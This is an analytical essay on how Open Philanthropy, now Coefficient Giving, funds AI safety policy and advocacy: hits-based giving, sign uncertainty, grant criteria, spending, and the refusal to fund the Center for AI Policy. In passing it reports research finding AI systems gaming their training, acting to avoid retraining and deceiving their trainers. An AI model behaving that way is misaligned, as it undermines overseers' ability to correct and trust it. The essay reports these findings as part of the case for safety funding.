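# How Open Philanthropy funds AI safety policy and advocacy work whose impact cannot be measured

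## The funder and its case for grants that will probably fail

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advises wealthy donors on what to fund and directs their money there. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence of saving or improving lives cheaply. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and went to GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell and Good Ventures then started GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could look into any cause. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and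 dropped "Project" from its name in 2019.

Good Ventures still pays for most of the grants. It has no staff of its own, and Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving says it has directed over $8 billion since 2014, in more than 6,000 grants. It began funding AI work in 2015, and its other causes include malaria, housing and farm animals. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The organisation changed its name mainly because it had a growing number of these other donors.

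Alexander Berger, now Open Philanthropy's chief executive, credited Karnofsky in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment* (2024) with doing far more than anyone else to set the organisation's culture and views. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end the confusion about that, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on the discussion site LessWrong.

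### Why GiveWell's method does not carry over to policy

GiveWell's *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2016) requires rigorous studies of a programme, ideally more than one, and benefits that should hold for large populations. Few programmes meet this standard, and most that do are in health, such as handing out bed nets against malaria. Researchers can compare places that got nets with places that did not, the charity can count the nets, and both can correct mistakes when they repeat the work the next year. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Berger puts the cost of saving a life through the best-studied health programmes at around $5,000.

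Someone who pays for a campaign to change an AI law has almost none of this. The bill comes up once, several groups push for it at the same time, and legislators have their own reasons for voting as they do. Even if the law passes and prevents a catastrophe, no statistic will show it. Coefficient Giving (2025) acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is of little use across its work on catastrophic risks, so staff choose intermediate goals that seem important and use their judgement to rank candidate grants against each other.

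GiveWell looks for charities it can recommend using information that anyone can see and verify. Policy work also makes this standard harder to meet. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, pointed out that a full public account of a policy grantee's plans helps the people trying to defeat them.

### The argument of "Hits-based giving"

A funder that cannot measure results before or after making a grant needs another reason to think its money does good. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 4 April 2016) offers one based on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one of two $1 million grants will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (1 × 500 and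 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 0), so Karnofsky would regard them as equally promising. He is willing to fund work that is more than 90% likely to fail if success would do enough good, though he does not prefer risk for its own sake.

The arithmetic is sound, but the example assumes the odds are known. If the true chance of success is 5%, the second grant prevents 250 deaths in expectation, half as many as the safe one. For most policy grants, nobody could tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance. Karnofsky acknowledges that a precise figure is often impossible to get, so his case depends on general reasons to expect that risky grants will often be the better choice.

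The first comes from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, a rise in harvests that by one common estimate saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States spent years funding a legal movement whose success they could not have predicted and which, according to the political scientist Steve Teles, profoundly changed the legal profession. Karnofsky chose these examples for the size of their effects and leaves open whether each was for the better. He argues that a portfolio with one such project and many failures would still have done very well per dollar.

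He also asks what philanthropists can do that governments and investors cannot. Philanthropists have less money, but they don't need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public. They can therefore fund an idea that is decades from producing results, or one whose importance only a specialist would see. This seems right, and it fits AI safety in 2015 rather well, when few other donors took the subject seriously. But it explains only why philanthropists can make such bets, not how often the bets succeed.

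The final part of the case is a comparison with venture capital, where investors expect most of their start-ups to fail and a few huge successes to pay for the rest. Karnofsky thinks this pattern may suit philanthropy even better, since donors can wait longer and need no financial return. But venture capitalists eventually find out which companies made money, and Coefficient Giving itself lists poor feedback among philanthropy's weaknesses. An unprofitable company runs out of money and closes, but nothing similar happens to a funder whose grants do no good. A failed campaign can also set back the policy it was meant to promote, while investors in a failed start-up lose only their stake.

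### The rules Karnofsky drops and the rules he keeps

After arguing for hits, Karnofsky tests each ordinary rule of careful giving by asking whether the best grant imaginable would fit it. He rejects any rule that would systematically have kept a funder away from something like the Green Revolution, even if the rule is sensible elsewhere.

He does not require strong evidence before making a grant. Such evidence takes long and well-funded effort to produce, so other donors have usually arrived by the time an idea has it, and attempts to influence policy or science are hard to test in advance. He also does not require a high chance of success, because only strong evidence could justify that much confidence. He does not defer to experts, since helping to change expert opinion on an important question would itself be a hit. He would worry if no experienced person agreed with him, but he is ready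 to pick a side where experts disagree. He is also willing to enter controversies and fund one side.

Open Philanthropy also gave up on fully justifying its grants in writing. Karnofsky feared that staff who had to defend each grant in public would drift towards grants that are easy to defend. So staff argued for a grant in an internal document, and other staff wrote a public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

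Karnofsky is unusually frank about conflicts of interest. He and many of the staff belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and their friends were often the obvious advisers and grantees. He lived in the same house as some of his friends. If he asked his friends to recuse themselves, he would lose the advice he valued most, and where a handful of grants produce most of the good, missing one idea could mean losing much of that good. Instead of setting a strict rule, Open Philanthropy promised that staff would disclose their connections to whoever made the decision, look for the best counter-arguments, and consult colleagues who had no such ties.

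Karnofsky still chooses projects by the three criteria the organisation applies to whole causes: importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are spending) and tractability (whether more money can lead to progress). Since he cannot put a probability on every outcome, he looks at the best plausible case to judge how much a project matters and at the worst to judge how cautious to be. Someone on the staff must know the field deeply, or have earned the trust of a person who does. That includes knowing the other funders well enough to tell whether they overlooked an idea or turned it down for good reason.

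Karnofsky argues that few people should decide on a grant, because a compromise among many is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. In 2016 he and Tuna had to approve every grant, but the aim was to leave each field largely to the person who knew it best. He applies the same reasoning to grantees, and would rather give a strong leader money with few or no conditions than hire someone ordinary to carry out the funder's plan. His ideal grant seems strange to him when a trusted specialist first proposes it, but the specialist turns out to have thought through every objection he raises.

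Much depends on that conversation. It is a decent test of whether the specialist has done the work, but it is much less likely to reveal a mistake that both people share, and two people from the same movement will share some.

### How well the argument holds up

An obvious objection to the historical cases is that Karnofsky picked them because they succeeded. They don't show how many failed projects each success has to make up for. He replies in a footnote that he did not draw them from a huge pool, since anyone listing the leading philanthropists in those fields beforehand would probably have had a short list that included these names. That limits the number of donors he could have chosen from, but not the number of projects each donor funded, and it doesn't show how much the failures cost.

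In the largest case, even a small share of the credit would make up for a very long run of failed grants. At Berger's $5,000 a life, saving a billion people would be worth $5 trillion. If the Rockefeller Foundation deserves only 1% of the credit, its share is still $50 billion, about six times everything Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving have ever directed. It is harder to know whether a funder can find another such success on purpose. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 for a study of this question. Wildeford argued that with poor selection, hits-based giving becomes random giving, and that a random project may well do less good than the best global poverty charity already known.

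The conservative legal movement is the example closest to AI policy, and the only one whose achievements nobody has counted in anything like lives saved. *Hits-Based Giving*, the current and shorter version of Coefficient Giving's essay, replaces it with the polio vaccine, so all three historical cases are now scientific research that led to a product. For policy, Coefficient Giving points to its own record, above all its early support for the movement to loosen American zoning laws, which has since won major reforms in California and New York. These examples were also chosen because they succeeded, though the organisation now lists disappointments beside them, including its advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, where most of the proposed public funding never came through.

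Karnofsky's own earlier work raises a more awkward objection. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he criticized donors who act on rough expected-value calculations whatever the result. His examples included a calculation that political advocacy for foreign aid was 8 to 22 times as good as a gift to the charity VillageReach, and the claim that preventing human extinction is worth funding at any imaginable probability of success. He preferred options with strong evidence of doing a lot of good to those with weak evidence of doing far more.

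The reasoning was mathematical, and it implied that a more extravagant estimate should count for less if its error grows in proportion. Suppose experience suggests that the value of one's actions follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then offers an estimate of X, so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes's rule, the standard way to combine a prior belief with new evidence, weights the prior average and the new estimate by the inverse of their variances, which gives a revised estimate of X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 shrinks to about 0.01.

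The two essays can be reconciled, but only by relying on claims that have little support in AI policy. The shrinkage is this severe because it assumes a bell curve, which makes huge successes almost impossible, and because it assumes that the error grows along with the claim. If philanthropy is a business of rare, enormous hits, the first assumption is wrong, and if a specialist's deep knowledge makes the estimate more reliable, the second is too. Both are empirical claims, and for AI policy little supports either beyond the judgement of the people making the grants. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that using judgement instead of a formula doesn't remove the problem, because a donor who compares many uncertain options informally and takes the most attractive will still tend to choose one that looks better than it is. Coefficient Giving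 now concedes part of this. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and counts that as a practical reason to favour safer grants. It also asks for clear goals and good track records, and has staff forecast the odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out.

Karnofsky tests the rules he discards by considering the good grants they would have blocked, but he ignores the bad grants they would also have blocked. Evidence, expert opinion, public justification and distance from one's friends all help catch errors, and he loosens these requirements together.

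Karnofsky had a reason to distrust at least one of these checks, expert support. *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) describes how, for years, he took the lack of expert support for worries about advanced AI as a sign that experts had good answers to them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in the field, he came to think that most researchers had no such answers and had not engaged with the question. Relying on expert support had misled him on what became one of the organisation's main causes. This is only one case, though, and he also concluded that he should give more weight to arguments that effective altruists were taking seriously, which makes the problem of the closed circle worse.

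Karnofsky acknowledges that a funder working this way will look overconfident and underinformed, and will run a real risk of being so. In his view, an arrogant funder is certain of its views and jumps to conclusions, while a good hits-based funder states its doubts and works hard to understand the case against its own ideas. A good funder also keeps to common-sense ethics and does not deceive or coerce people for the sake of its goal. Outsiders can judge some of this from what a funder publishes and how it treats people, but they can hardly judge whether it has understood the other side unless it shows its reasoning.

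For that Karnofsky relied on public write-ups. They would often fail to convince, he warned, but a reader should be able to learn four things from them:

- the main points for and against the decision, as the funder sees them
- the premises on which its view depends
- the process it followed
- what the reader could do to reach a confident opinion of their own

This standard is modest but useful, since readers who know the premises can at least attack them. Open Philanthropy soon stopped applying it to every grant. It had published a detailed account of most grants, but in September 2016, five months after the essay, Karnofsky announced that it no longer did so for each one and would write at length only about those that seemed representative or instructive. Two blog posts on the case for working on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours and still gave only an outline, and general readers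 rarely sent useful criticism. He also began to avoid the word "transparency" because it suggested more completeness than he meant to offer. According to a note that Open Philanthropy added to the essay, it has not written publicly about personal relationships with its partner organisations since August 2017, so outsiders can no longer see which grants called for precautions against conflicts of interest.

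## How the case was applied to AI policy

Open Philanthropy said little publicly about its AI policy grants until 2020, when Luke Muehlhauser, who led the programme, wrote *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The programme aimed to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's term for software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser defined AI governance as any norms, laws, politics or institutions that affect how AI turns out for society, including the rules companies set for themselves.

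### A model from the end of the Cold War

His example of success came from nuclear security. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear sites. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the danger, and Ash Carter, later US defence secretary, wrote its report with several colleagues. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to two senators, Democrat Sam Nunn and Republican Richard Lugar. Nunn recalled that he and Lugar built a consensus among their colleagues within three to four weeks. The Nunn–Lugar Act paid for former Soviet states to take apart their weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and over 900 intercontinental missiles.

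The case appeals to a hits-based funder because the foundations paid for a report and the government then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem. But the foundations' counterfactual impact, the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them, is hard to know. According to Carter, whom Muehlhauser quotes in a footnote, the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them. The report may still have mattered a great deal, because Nunn and Lugar could use it to persuade other senators, but the foundations' share of the credit could also be quite small.

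Muehlhauser uses the comparison only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He doesn't suggest that AI risks resemble loose nuclear weapons or that arms control for AI should be an urgent priority. One important difference for a funder is that well-informed people disagree even about which outcome they want from AI policy. In 1991, hardly anyone thought the world would be safer with Soviet warheads unguarded, so the foundations knew which outcome they wanted.

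### Why possible harm is worse than probable failure

Muehlhauser often didn't know whether reaching an intermediate goal, such as a law or standard meant to improve the final outcome, would do good or harm. He called this problem sign uncertainty. Stricter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum, but it might also leave too little time to make the technology safe.

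He illustrated the downside with two imaginary $1 million grants. Each has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but one could also do as much harm.

| | Chance of no effect | Chance of +100 units | Chance of −100 units | Expected value | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that can only fail | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| Grant that can also do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |

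The harmful outcome is half as likely as the good one, yet it halves the grant's expected value. A grant that cannot do harm would be worth 20 units even if it achieved nothing 80% of the time. If the risky grant's chance of harm rose from 20% to 40%, its expected value would fall to zero.

This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, as Muehlhauser insists, but it limits the argument of Karnofsky's 2016 essay, which relied on examples of grants that either succeed or do nothing. A funder can make many grants of that sort, but far fewer that might make things worse. Muehlhauser encountered this risk more often in AI governance than in grants to technical researchers, and it often reduced a goal's expected return enough that he gave the goal low priority.

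He therefore favoured research into how AI might develop and which goals would help. He also funded scholarships, career advice, and training and advice for governments and companies. He funded advocacy for the few goals he had come to think were good, such as making more people aware of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe. But he had no concrete list of such goals, because his expectations about their effects kept changing. The 37 grants he listed, from 2015 to 2020, went mostly to universities, think tanks and research groups.

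Research and training also carry sign uncertainty. People who learn to influence AI policy will eventually push for particular policies, and the funder doesn't know in advance whether those will be good. But grantees can choose their goals later, when they should know more. This helps only if they do learn more before the important decisions come.

### From a search for goals to a list of them

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave his personal view of why the programme struggled to find enough good grants. Its priorities came from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future matters enormously, and few longtermists had the skills for AI policy. He could fund people who weren't longtermists, but only if he knew which goals they should pursue. Research might have helped him identify those goals, but he found it hard to design useful projects for researchers who didn't already think about the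 problem as he did.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with the most experienced people in the field. They did not agree even on whether slower AI progress would be safer, and he thought there might be less consensus than a few years before. One reader objected that hardly anyone had seriously tried to work out which goals to pursue, and that basic steps such as listing plausible goals had not been taken. Muehlhauser advised building skills and credibility for a future "crunch time", when people in government and the leading companies would make the most important decisions. He guessed that this period, if it came before 2100, would probably begin between 2025 and 2060.

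By April 2023 he had goals to suggest. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, proposed four ways for the government to control the most powerful models and the chips that train them:

- export controls on the models
- security features on the most advanced chips
- tracking of those chips, with licences for large clusters of them
- licences to develop the models

Four more ideas would require the developers to protect their models from theft, submit them to safety tests that included an independent auditor, report certain incidents, and accept clearer liability for harm. The remaining four were public funding for AI safety research, public funding for research on defensive computer security, permission for companies to cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly.

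He cautioned that the list gave his own opinions and not Open Philanthropy's, that nobody had worked out the details, and that any of the measures could do more harm than good. He disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, which several of the measures would regulate, though he held no shares and received no pay. He thought the US generally regulates too much. But half of the AI experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and he thought this justified ambitious rules.

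Many of the measures would give a government information or let it act later. This makes them a sensible choice for someone unsure how dangerous AI will be, because a government that can shut down a cluster need not do so. Muehlhauser made a similar point about laws that only slow AI down, saying he cared more about being able to slow it during the most dangerous period than about slowing it immediately.

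His omission of subsidies for American chip factories and AI research shows how unstable such judgements can be. A year earlier he had weakly favoured them. By 2023 he weakly expected them to do harm, because they might bring powerful AI sooner, and he added that more analysis could change his mind again. A funder who had relied on his earlier view to pay for a campaign for these subsidies in 2022 could not have taken the money back when he changed it.

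### The 2025 strategy

In 2025, Open Philanthropy published a fuller strategy, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who had recently taken charge of its grants on AI and biosecurity. They quoted Muehlhauser's questions from 2020 and acknowledged that substantial uncertainty remained. But since 2020, AI had improved quickly, heads of the leading companies had called the risk of catastrophe a global priority, and researchers had seen AI systems game their training or act strategically to avoid retraining. AI safety had also acquired well-funded opponents.

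Open Philanthropy divides the work into three parts: visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, mainly by testing them, but it also includes broad public awareness of where AI is heading. Safeguards are the technical methods and policies that prevent the worst outcomes. One listed example is California's SB 53, a bill on the safety and security practices of large AI developers. Capacity is the supply of skilled people and institutions. Open Philanthropy had funded only some of the work it lists, so a listing shows approval but not necessarily funding. It is sceptical of AI rules that would do little about the worst risks, and often finds rules against smaller harms too restrictive.

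Berger and Oehlsen want AI safety to keep support in both American parties. A law usually needs some support from each, and a campaign that made safety one party's cause could get its bill passed but make later bills harder to pass. Advocacy can also do harm in this way, and a grantmaker who looks only at whether the bill passed could easily miss it.

They also deliberately fund people who disagree with them and with each other. One group they supported found that language models could help people with little laboratory training to develop new pathogens, while RAND, a think tank they also supported, found in a paper that the models of the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. They gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their own thinking about AI risk. This is a good policy for research, where a disagreement can show which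 evidence is missing. It is less useful for campaigns, because if a funder pays one group to campaign for a law and another to campaign against it, their efforts may cancel out.

### What applicants had to show

The public could see how the organisation put this into practice in its open call for AI governance proposals, which closed on 25 January 2026. Most of the subject areas in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* ask for people to develop and vet ideas, whether for governments, companies, international agreements or the law. None asks for a campaign to get an idea adopted, though the call left room for exceptional proposals on other subjects. Staff judged each application as a whole, and six considerations were prominent:

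- theory of change: whether there is a plausible path from the proposed work to a lower risk of catastrophe
- track record: past success with similar projects, or other signs of promise
- strategic judgment: the ability to make good decisions under uncertainty or time pressure, and to explain the reasoning
- project risks: whether applicants know the main ways the project could fail or do harm, and which of them matter most
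- cost-effectiveness: whether the budget is reasonable for the planned work, counting the time it takes from other people
- scale: for a first grant, usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years

The first three criteria mattered most in the initial round, when applicants filled in a form meant to take no more than an hour. Despite its name, the cost-effectiveness criterion doesn't require an estimate of good done per dollar. The criteria mostly assess the people and the plan, which a grantmaker can examine before making a grant. Critics have disputed how well they assess these, but it is hard to see what else a funder could use when nobody can measure the result.

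Coefficient Giving starts with a modest grant and considers a larger one when it has more evidence of success, which is a sensible response to the difficulty of measuring impact. For a policy project, though, the evidence after two years will often be that the group published good work and that officials read it. That evidence is useful, but it doesn't show whether the policy was good.

### Larger and faster grants

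Coefficient Giving closed the call because it wanted staff to spend more time looking for gaps themselves. It also expected to spend more on AI governance in 2026. Its total spending on AI safety depends on what is included. The annual letter from March 2026 gives a figure only for technical research, on which Coefficient Giving more than tripled its spending in 2025. The wider total in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which Oehlsen wrote for Coefficient Giving in September, covers technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, but not biosecurity. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the organisation is on course to give $2 billion across all causes in 2026.

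| What the figure counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46 million | $157 million | not given |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| All causes | not given | over $1 billion | $2 billion |

AI safety would therefore receive about half of the money Coefficient Giving gives in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, although the March letter had said that AI giving might not rise much this year. These figures don't show how much goes to policy work. The large grants Oehlsen describes went to other work, including $160 million for a new organisation doing alignment research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

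Oehlsen is in a hurry because she thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because she wants organisations to grow now so that they can make good use of a wave of new donations. Much of that money may come from people who work at AI companies. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". It would still be in a delicate position if it relied on Anthropic donors while funding proposals to regulate the company.

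Approvals have also become faster. In 2016 Karnofsky and Tuna had to approve every grant, whereas a typical one now needs the active agreement of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Fast approval carries little risk when the worst likely result is a wasted grant, but it is riskier for a campaign that might backfire, because part of the purpose of a longer investigation is to find out how that could happen.

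Oehlsen also announced Project Tailwind, a search for people to found ambitious new AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving argues in *Project Tailwind* that AI needs institutions like aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors, and has only begun to get them. Coefficient Giving offers early funding, sends out talent scouts and pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. It aims to decide quickly once it has spoken to an applicant, and automatically rejects proposals not directly about catastrophic risks from AI. The governance call had generally discouraged new organisations with broad aims, so Tailwind changes what the funder is willing to start.

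### Caution when there is less time

In 2020 nobody knew which goals were good, but there seemed to be time to find out. There is now much less time, and Coefficient Giving no longer treats uncertainty as a reason to hold back. In its March letter, it says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it diversifies its grants and supports work that looks good across many possible futures. Oehlsen is unsure when transformative AI will come, but thinks most of the work is worth doing even if the technology arrives later than she expects.

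This answer is reasonable for most of the portfolio, but it leaves a gap for contested policy goals. A deadline makes waiting more harmful, but it isn't evidence about which law would help. If the stakes in Muehlhauser's example were ten times as high, the grant that can only fail would be worth 400 units and the one that can also do harm would be worth 200, so the chance of harm would still halve the value. But a funder that requires a minimum return might now accept the risky grant, even though nobody had become surer that its goal was good. The funder should do so only if its other options had not improved just as much. If harm were as likely as benefit, the grant would be worth nothing however high the stakes.

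Only better evidence about particular measures can reduce the chance of harm itself. Experiments in which AI systems deceive their trainers make the danger more credible, but they don't show that a given law would reduce it. The remaining doubt seems fairly small for safety tests and better computer security, but it is much larger for a public campaign, whose effect depends on how legislators, companies and opponents react.

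## Which advocacy is funded, and the dispute over grassroots campaigns

Open Philanthropy has funded a good deal of work meant to influence legislators, but seldom groups that mainly lobby. A former advocate who reviewed its published grants in 2025 found only one large contribution to such a group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Supporters of grassroots advocacy, which organises members of the public to press for policy through protests, petitions and contact with legislators, think this is a serious mistake. Some allies of the Trump administration complain instead that the same donors already pay to frighten the public about AI.

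### The funder's stated reasons

Muehlhauser answered some of the critics in November 2024 on the EA Forum, the main online discussion site of effective altruism. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down most of the proposals it saw, and that outsiders who guessed why were usually wrong. Often the staff liked the work but thought another funder suited it better, or had other priorities that quarter. For instance, a policy group outside the US may do better with local donors, and some groups want money from a funder with no ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 other philanthropists, and over the previous year it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars of their money to groups working on catastrophic risks.

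He also said that most of the AI money had gone to training people and to basic research, rather than to advocacy of specific measures, because Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risk was, which dangers were worst and what would reduce them. He had described much the same sign uncertainty in 2020.

None of these reasons is specific to grassroots work. Muehlhauser did not mention protests or petitions, so any policy on them is an inference from his post. The nearest thing to a direct explanation is a LessWrong comment by another staff member, who stressed that it was a personal opinion. The staff member was unsure what to make of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. Making the public more aware of the danger seemed good to them, as did a protest at which activists gave Meta employees copies of a research paper. They found calls for a pause more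 complicated because the public seemed to like the idea, but it might put off the experts whom policymakers consult, and the activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

The employee wanted advocates to do what they were good at, even if some other kind of advocacy was more neglected, because a clumsy campaign can harm everyone else's efforts. That is a reason to choose carefully among grassroots groups rather than avoid them all.

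### What Good Ventures would not pay for

Some limits came from the donors. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and said that by default it would not enter new ones soon. Most of the areas people named in the discussion, such as the welfare of wild animals and digital minds, were unrelated to AI policy. But Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' attention. Moskovitz said controversial grants burdened him in ways beyond the money spent, and gave as one example his anxiety about retaliation for his political work. Funding a protest group could easily burden him in this way, though he did not say so.

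Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser confirmed this when a reader asked, but thought it made little practical difference, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work and his team had found only a few good projects in years of looking. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had lost some of its Open Philanthropy funding, thought the problem was that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do the work, rather than a lack of projects.

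Good Ventures loosened this restriction in October 2025, when it became open to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants, which it considers case by case. The restriction also matters less than it did, because other donors supplied about a fifth of the money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025.

### The advocacy that does get money

Open Philanthropy has funded policy advocacy by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy analyst Sam Hammond. The employee who commented on PauseAI said both are good at communicating policy ideas to important audiences and are well informed about the problems that policy has to solve.

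A much larger sum has gone to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs fellowships and makes grants that place reporters in newsrooms to cover AI companies and policy. *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in Manifund's database of AI safety grants, lists five grants from Coefficient Giving totaling $23.1 million, or 89% of the Center's recorded funding. The grants show that Coefficient Giving will spend heavily to inform the public, even though nobody can measure how an article affects the risk of a catastrophe. Reporters are not advocates, however, and may well write stories that the funder dislikes.

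For comparison, the former advocate guesses that all funders together give about $20 million a year to direct advocacy on AI safety. That would be 2.5% of the field's money, though the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

### The Center for AI Policy

The best-documented case of a group being refused funding is the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress from Washington for about two years and closed in 2025 when it ran out of money. It was a 501(c)(4), a kind of US nonprofit that may lobby freely, whereas an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), may lobby only within limits. Donors get a tax deduction only for gifts to the charity.

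The Center drafted a model law that would require developers to get a licence for the most powerful AI systems, have independent auditors evaluate those systems, and let the government shut down a system that was going out of control. Each year it also proposed smaller measures with a better chance of passing, such as protection for whistleblowers. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers, ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them, and endorsed about a dozen bills. Congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to draft bills in three cases. One of these changes gave a safety office wider powers.

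Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, published the email in which Open Philanthropy turned the Center down. Open Philanthropy thought highly of the Center's policy ideas and acknowledged that the Center had made some headway with policymakers. But it applied an "especially high bar" to 501(c)(4) groups, because they are politically sensitive and tax rules make their funding scarce, and it judged that the Center's counterfactual impact fell short. It doubted the staff's "political aptitudes" and found their lobbying record better than it had first thought but still not strong enough. It also said that several other groups were now doing great work in the same field.

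The two sides disagreed little about policy. Muehlhauser's 2023 list of tentative ideas and the Center's model law both included licences, independent audits, secure chips, clearer liability and an emergency shutdown. In the email, Open Philanthropy also named early efforts to build grassroots support as one of the Center's strengths. It pointed out that an ordinary charity could do such work, so the high bar for 501(c)(4) groups need not apply to it.

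Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, two other funders that came out of effective altruism, also turned the Center down, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it. The former advocate quoted above, who worked at the Center, has written that it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders said these failings had hurt the Center's fundraising more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the former advocate came to give the failings more weight.

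The same person says nobody really knows whether the Center made a difference. It spent much of its time on relationships that might have helped in a later crisis. Its three edits to draft bills in two years could be a poor result or an excellent one, depending on whether the bills pass and whether the clauses ever matter. Open Philanthropy had to judge the people instead, and the Center's own account partly supports the funder's doubts about them.

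### The case for more advocates

Green-Lowe complains more broadly that the field has its priorities backwards. He estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and his former colleague thinks five is more realistic. He argues that researchers have already produced a dozen good ideas, but almost nobody turns them into bills or persuades Congress to pass them. He guesses that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Staffers with so little time won't hear about an idea unless somebody brings it to them, and AI companies can afford to send many lobbyists with other ideas.

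He is surely right that a good policy does not pass by itself. But the ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows what the right ratio is. It also matters whether the ideas are ready. Muehlhauser's list also had a dozen ideas, and he called all of them tentative.

Green-Lowe's figure for staffers' time also partly supports funders' worry that a weak group uses up attention that a better one needs. His former colleague replies that good advocacy creates more attention. Representative Bill Foster went to other AI safety events after speaking at one where the Center demonstrated dangers of AI. One case proves little, but it shows that the supply of attention isn't completely fixed.

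Funders also affect the supply of advocates. According to the former employee, more than ten fellowships train people for AI safety research but none trains them directly for advocacy, so most advocates in the field already have a decade or more of experience. If funders find few advocates they trust, that is partly because they have paid to train so few. Open Philanthropy did appear willing to consider an organisation that would train advocates.

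In 2024, Michael Dickens, an individual donor, made a broader case for campaigns to pause AI. Dickens guessed that the technical research needed to make advanced AI safe would cost around $100 billion, and that the world would spend only about $1 billion on it in time. Both guesses were very uncertain, so another dollar of research still had some chance of making the difference. But in Dickens's rough model, a dollar spent on policy did about three times as much good. Dickens had chosen policy before building the model and admitted that its numbers were made up. Research would do more good than policy if researchers had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help.

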